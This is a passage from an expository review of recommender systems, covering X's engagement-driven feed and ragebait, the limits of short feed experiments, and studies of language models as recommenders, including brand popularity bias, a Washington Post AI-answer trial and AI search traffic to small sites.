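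The data are consistent with this loop but do not establish it. Only 6.8% of users' responses were replies, so the figures for replies probably depend on about 65 of the 961 responses with labelled values, which came from 149 people. The regression also pooled posts from all users. It showed that the feed promoted tradition, obedience to rules and security, and demoted caring and concern for others. If the algorithm did that for everyone, people who care little about tradition would get a mismatched feed even if they never replied to anything. The researchers write that future work must test the mechanism causally.

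News accounts have been less careful. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) opens by stating that the algorithm learns what people hate and shows them more of it, though it also quotes Epstein calling the study observational. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from the university where the researchers did much of the work, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper reports that users are less likely to like or repost such content, and likes and reposts are far more common than replies.

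The proposed loop still clearly illustrates how exploitation can occur without producing a bubble of agreement. Suppose a user likes 10% of the posts they agree with and replies to 0.1%, but likes 1% of the posts that annoy them and replies to 0.6%. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as in X's 2023 documentation, an agreeable post scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.127 and an annoying one 0.01 + 27 × 0.006 = 0.172. A greedy algorithm shows the annoying post, and each reply becomes training data that confirms the prediction.

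Exploration would not correct this, because the predictions are already accurate. X would have to change what it counts as a good response. In the example, the agreeable post ranks higher if a reply counts less than 18 times as much as a like. After the paper appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged in a post quoted by 404 Media that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait". The company had since made predicted replies count 15 times as much when the post came from a friend, which Bier said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The 2024 data therefore come from an earlier version of the feed.

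A mismatch in values does not mean that people see a fair range of political opinion. The analysis covered posts from accounts that users followed. A left-wing account that shares a right-wing politician's speech to mock it may spread values its readers reject while confirming their opinions.

Ranking by users' stated values instead would change feeds a great deal. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found an average correlation of 0.06 (Kendall's tau) between the two rankings, which means that they put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time. But this remedy for feeds that provoke people could create the kind of bubble that Pariser feared. Epstein warned in the interview with 404 Media that feeds ranked by values could become "value echo chambers".

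### What short trials cannot detect

An experiment that finds no average effect can miss a large effect on a few people. In the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, the smallest detectable change in dislike of the other party was 0.019 standard deviations. If the intervention had moved 1% of users by a full standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would have moved by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little to detect. At the time, 1% of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users was 2.3 million people. Nyhan and colleagues looked for differences between groups, such as people with more extreme views, and found none, but a susceptible minority may not share any trait that surveys measure.

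Small effects could also accumulate. An effect of 0.01 standard deviations every three months would be too small to detect in any one trial, but would add up to 0.4 over ten years if none of it faded. Nobody knows whether the political effects of feeds accumulate or fade. Early exposure may matter most, which these trials could miss because most participants had already used the platforms for a long time. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021) describes automated Twitter accounts that started by following different news sources and then behaved alike. The first accounts they followed strongly affected the politics of what they later saw. But bots have no opinions to change, so this is evidence only about exposure.

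Trials also miss changes in what people write. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) reports that users felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts selected by Twitter's engagement ranking than after reading a chronological feed. If such a ranking favors angry posts, politicians and commentators may write more of them, and both the treatment and control groups would then read them. Comparing the groups would miss this effect, just as an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit of discoveries that reach everyone.

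### Political balance is not discovery

A feed could be balanced between left and right yet draw every post from the same ten famous accounts, or it could introduce a new writer every day, all from the same party. Experiments on users' opinions do not measure which kind of feed a platform provides. Liu and colleagues note that their design kept the supply of videos largely fixed, so no new creator could have emerged during the experiment.

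The feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected give some indirect evidence on this point. The median post in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Part of the gap exists because a chronological feed shows the newest posts, which have had less time to collect likes. But three-quarters of the posts in the algorithmic feed had at least 174 likes, so posts that few people had noticed rarely appeared there. News organisations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic feed, while activists and entertainers gained share, so the algorithm did not favour every kind of established account.

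A chronological feed gives small accounts a better chance of reaching their followers, but it does not help them reach anyone else. Google gave unknown videos a trial audience, but none of the political experiments did the same for unknown accounts, so they cannot show whether X leaves good new accounts undiscovered.

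## Language models as recommenders

A conventional recommender selects from a known list of items. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can recommend a running shoe without scoring a catalogue of shoes, because it writes its suggestions using a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* that nobody specifies which brands a language model may name. The same question can also produce a different list the next time.

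Exploration requires learning from the result, so variation in a language model's suggestions doesn't count as exploration. A model that answers only from its training doesn't record how people respond to each item, so an unusual suggestion doesn't improve the next one. Unless a company supplies the data, the model also has no record of what the user has bought or what similar people chose.

Hu (2025), in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, tested how well models match people to items. Each question gave a person's history and ten items, and the correct answer was the item that a conventional recommender had matched to that person. The best model was right 13% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Models did much better when general knowledge helped. One picked the brand of a shopper's next purchase from four options 78% of the time. In a test with only 122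 listening histories, GPT-4o predicted the next artist slightly more often than a model trained for that task (55% versus 51%). The ten-item test suggests that general knowledge is a poor substitute for data on what similar people chose, although the models are now old and the test measures agreement with another recommender rather than users' satisfaction.

### Popularity learned from text

Without click data, a language model has to judge popularity largely from its training text. Most companies keep that text secret, but the developers of the OLMo models publish theirs. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of people, places, organisations, artworks and products across all 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of the OLMo text. For each type, they kept the 200 names with the most mentions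 and the 200 with the fewest from a random sample of 5,000. They then asked two OLMo models to pick the more popular name in many pairs, and used the answers to rank the names.

The rankings had an average correlation with the number of mentions of 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one. These figures are inflated because the researchers included only the most common and the rarest names. Separating the common names from the rare ones and ordering each group at random would already give a correlation of 0.75. Within the common names, the correlations were 0.45 for the smaller model and 0.51 for the larger one, and within the rare names they were 0.28 and 0.31. Wikipedia page views were less closely correlated with the number of mentions, at 0.41 for the common names and 0.10 for the rare ones.

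The models' judgments therefore follow the training text, but only moderately. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the text matters more than real-world popularity. However, all their correlations are with the number of mentions, and they do not compare the models' judgments directly with page views.

### How attention can amplify frequent items

A model might also exaggerate the frequencies in its data. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, trace one way this could happen to attention, the mechanism that decides how much weight each earlier part of the input gets. They analyse a recommender that has the same architecture as a language model but learns from clicks and purchases. In simplified form, the share of attention that item i receives is

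shareᵢ = nᵢ × e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ nⱼ × e^(sⱼ)

where nᵢ is the number of times the item appears in the history and sᵢ is a score for how relevant it seems.

Suppose a history contains 60 plays of song A and 40 of song B. If their scores are equal, A gets 60% of the attention. But each time a song is the right prediction, training moves its vector towards the context in which it was right. A is right more often, so its vector moves further, and it scores higher even in a context that suits both songs equally. If A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, A's weight becomes 60 × e^0.5 ≈ 99, against 40 for B, and its share of the attention rises to 71%.

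Han and colleagues assume that later training does not undo this early lead, but it might, because training penalises wrong predictions. Their proof covers only one simplified component, so it shows how amplification can arise but not how large it is in a real product. They add that a feedback loop would make little-known items disappear first, but such a loop requires click data that a chatbot may not have.

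### Famous wrong answers

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether models are more likely to choose a wrong answer when it is popular. They wrote several versions of each multiple-choice question, keeping the correct answer the same but varying the popularity of the wrong answers, measured by Wikipedia page views. They tested 22 open models and, on one set of 874 questions, five larger or more specialised ones. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models on that set.

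| Model | Random wrong answers | All wrong answers more famous than the correct one | One very famous wrong answer, two less famous | Correct answer the most famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 34.8% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 27.3% | 30.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | – | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | – | 64.6% |

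In tests by Abdallah and colleagues, changes in accuracy suggest that language models have a modest bias towards famous answers rather than a systematic preference for them. The small models' accuracy hardly changed when all the wrong answers were more famous than the correct one, or when the correct answer was the most famous. It fell by 4 to 6 points when a single very famous wrong answer stood among less famous ones. The two larger models lost 6 to 7 points when the wrong answers were famous and gained about 2 when the correct answer was the most famous. Abdallah and colleagues emphasise that models chose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time when all the wrong answers were more famous than the correct one. This is a poorer guide than accuracy, because every mistake in that version is a popular answer and random guessing would produce one 75% of the time.

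The researchers also devised a correction that marks down famous options, which raised accuracy by up to 54 points under strong popularity pressure. In those versions of the test, however, the correct answer is always the least famous option. A recommender that applied the same correction would also mark down popular items that suit the user.

### Recommendations from memory

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. When asked to name a brand, the models mostly gave the market leader, such as Nike, Chrome or Google. When asked to recommend brands and then pick one, their most common picks included Brooks, Firefox and DuckDuckGo. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories.

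When the models chose less popular brands, different models moved to the same alternatives, so their choices were still not varied. On average, the most common brand made up between 60% and 69% of the answers. Suppose the market leader sells 40% of running shoes, a specialist 10% and ten other brands 5% each, which gives an HHI of 0.195. If every buyer followed models that picked the specialist 65% of the time, sales would be far more concentrated, with an HHI of at least 0.42, even though the models had no bias towards the market leader.

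Parikh traced the shift through the training of three open models and found that part of it was already present in the text they learned from. Before any training in answering questions, one model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. A model's recommendations therefore depend on what people write when they give advice, as well as on how often they mention a brand. A later stage, which teaches a model which of two answers is better, raised the probability of the brand the model ended up recommending by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the training examples contained almost no brand recommendations.

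Another language model often judges which answer is better. In the one case where Parikh could test a single judge's influence, this stage moved a model's picks 8 points towards the judge's own preferences (uncertainty range 2 to 14). Preferences may therefore spread from one model to another without any user data. Parikh calls this a partial explanation.

Malthouse and colleagues asked six commercial models, with web search turned off, for up to five brands in each of five categories. They repeated each request 240 times. Every list of cordless drills contained the same five brands and left out established ones such as Craftsman and Black+Decker. The models' rankings had little connection with a market-research score for brand prominence, so the researchers report only limited popularity bias. But the rankings had a correlation of 0.63 with Google searches for the brand, another measure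 of popularity. As with conventional recommenders, the amount of bias found depends on how popularity is defined.

Some missing brands appeared when the questions were more detailed. When shoppers described themselves and what they needed, Craftsman went from none of the lists to 35%, and the outdoor brand L.L.Bean went from none to 5%. When the request used wording from the brands' own marketing, Craftsman appeared in 81% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 89%. The models had information about both brands, but a general question didn't elicit it. A conventional recommender has a similar problem when its retrieval stage misses a suitable item.

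### AI answers at The Washington Post

The strongest evidence on how such systems affect people comes from a randomised experiment on The Washington Post's search page. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed this experiment, which involved 37,561 readers in October and November 2024. Everyone who searched the site saw ordinary results from the same archive. Above these results, 10,922 of them also saw an AI answer that summarised and linked to up to five articles.

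The researchers sorted the articles into 58 topics and counted the articles readers opened and the AI answers on their screens. They measured variety partly by the "effective number of topics", which is e raised to the power of the Shannon entropy. Someone who reads equally about four topics scores 4.

| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics, average reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
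| Effective number of topics, whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Gini coefficient, whole group | 0.414 | 0.380 |
| Share of the ten most popular topics, whole group | 41.1% | 36.7% |
| Consumption of widely read topics, per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Consumption of other topics, per reader | 0.69 | 1.34 |

The unit in the last two rows is one article or answer. The "widely read topics" are the 14 that reached the most readers in the ordinary search group, and consumption of these topics rose by 69%. Across all 58 topics, any two readers also shared more and divided their attention more similarly.

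Readers could have more in common even as consumption spread out, because they received more of everything. Consumption of widely read topics grew, but consumption of other topics nearly doubled, so the widely read topics fell from 50% to 46% of the total. For example, one reader might see only a story about an election and another only a story about a hurricane. If AI answers add the hurricane and health to the first reader's news, and health and chess to the second's, each reader has three topics instead of one, and they share two instead of none. But the election and the hurricane fall from all of their combined news to half.

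Much of the change depends on counting an answer as consumed once it appears on the screen. The researchers also assume that each answer covers the topics of its cited articles equally, so an answer that cites five articles will usually count as broader than a single article. Total consumption rose 82%, but time on the site rose only 13%, so readers may have skimmed or ignored many answers.

When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles that people opened, the variety of individuals' reading did not change significantly. The share of readers who opened an article on a widely read topic fell from 36.9% to 35.1%. The group's reading still became less concentrated and shifted towards less popular topics. The evidence for greater collective diversity is therefore stronger than the evidence that individuals read more widely or had more in common.

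The cause of the shift is unclear. Readers with AI answers did not search for less popular topics, and the cited articles were no less popular than the ordinary results. However, these readers were 5 percentage points less likely to return to browsing the site after a search. This could explain part of the shift if the home page promotes the day's biggest stories.

The experiment also measured topics rather than individual articles. Readers might have spread their attention over more topics while reading the same few articles on each, so the results do not show whether good but obscure articles gained more readers.

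### Memory and retrieval

The brand tests and the newspaper trial studied systems that get their answers from different places, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. When asked to recommend a drill, a model without web search relies on associations from its training. The Post's system retrieves articles that match the reader's words, and the model then summarises them. Someone who searches for a local zoning dispute can get articles about it even if the model's training text hardly mentions the dispute.

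Retrieval alone can't explain the trial's results, though, because both groups searched the same archive with the same retrieval system. The trial measured what happens when a publisher adds AI answers and links to a search page. Retrieval explains why the model's memory had little chance to steer readers towards famous subjects. To measure the effect of retrieval, researchers would have to give people answers to the same questions, drawn from the model's memory for some and from an archive for others.

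Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, varied the information that models receive. They gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When the descriptions were identical apart from the name, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. But they estimate that in direct comparisons, an invented brand needed a lead of less than a tenth of a star in customer ratings to win half the time. With the smallest rating lead tested, GPT-4o mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet chose it 22% of the time.

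Choosing a familiar name when nothing else differs is reasonable, since a known company has a reputation to lose. The main obstacle for a new product in this test was the lack of information that set it apart. Retrieval could supply that information, but it could also supply false claims. In another experiment, invented brands whose descriptions cited fabricated clinical evidence beat the real brand 73% of the time, although the products were otherwise identical. When all nine invented brands used such language, the models chose the real brand 94% of the time.

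A chatbot with access to search may still answer from memory. When Parikh repeated the brand questions with Claude Opus 5.5 and made web search available, the model searched in none of the 42 categories. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) examined about 14,000 conversations with search-enabled models and found that 34% of Gemini's responses and 24% of GPT-4o's were generated without explicitly retrieving online content. The same product can therefore answer one question from memory, as in the brand tests, and use search for the next, as with the Post's search page.

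### Sources and shops on the open web

The trial used only the Post's archive, so it could not show whether AI answers concentrate attention on a few publishers. Studies of AI search engines provide some evidence. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines returned fewer sources than ordinary ones but spread them more evenly across websites. Most also returned less popular sites. The median site ranked 746th in popularity on the web for Google, 3,805th for Gemini and 713th for ChatGPT. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) also found that most AI search engines cited less popular sites than Google.

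A few sites receive a large share of citations. According to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the 25 most cited sites received 30% of ChatGPT's citations, 32% of Perplexity's and 16% of Copilot's. These engines work in broadly similar ways, so the differences suggest that design affects how concentrated citations are.

People may read an answer without opening the sources it cites, so citations don't measure visits. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) examined the sites that people reached through ChatGPT and Google. Across all households together, visits through ChatGPT were less concentrated than visits through Google. Within households that made at least five such visits a week through each service, visits through ChatGPT were more concentrated. Different households apparently kept returning to different sites. The study cites *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues,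 2026), which found that traffic from language models to other websites was no more concentrated than traffic from ordinary search.

Small sites can lose visits even if chatbots spread traffic more evenly than search engines do. Suppose a search engine sends 60 visits to large sites and 40 to small ones. A chatbot that replaces it answers most of the same questions itself and sends five visits to each group. Small sites now get half of the visits instead of 40%, but they have lost 35 of their 40 visits. UCLA Anderson Review describes research that found a similar loss for small sites after people adopted language models. Traffic to the millions of mostly small sites that make up the bottom quarter of the web's traffic fell by 41.8%, while traffic to the 500 busiest sites did not fall significantly.

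*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's chatbot conversations to their later browsing. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand before a chatbot recommended it, 7.2% searched for the brand on Google in the following week, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier periods. The share who visited the brand's own site rose from 3.1% to 5.5%. Similar brands that the chatbot had not named gained far less, which makes it more likely that the recommendation caused the increase. But the study did not assign recommendations at random, and both researchers work for a company that measures brands' visibility in AI answers.

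Iannelli and Ai found no reliable difference in how much chatbot recommendations helped familiar and less familiar brands. Chris Anderson's long-tail argument would suggest that recommendations help obscure brands most, because people already know the famous ones. The study did not measure whether sales became more concentrated. If a recommendation has about the same effect for any brand, whether sales become more concentrated depends mainly on which brands the chatbots name.
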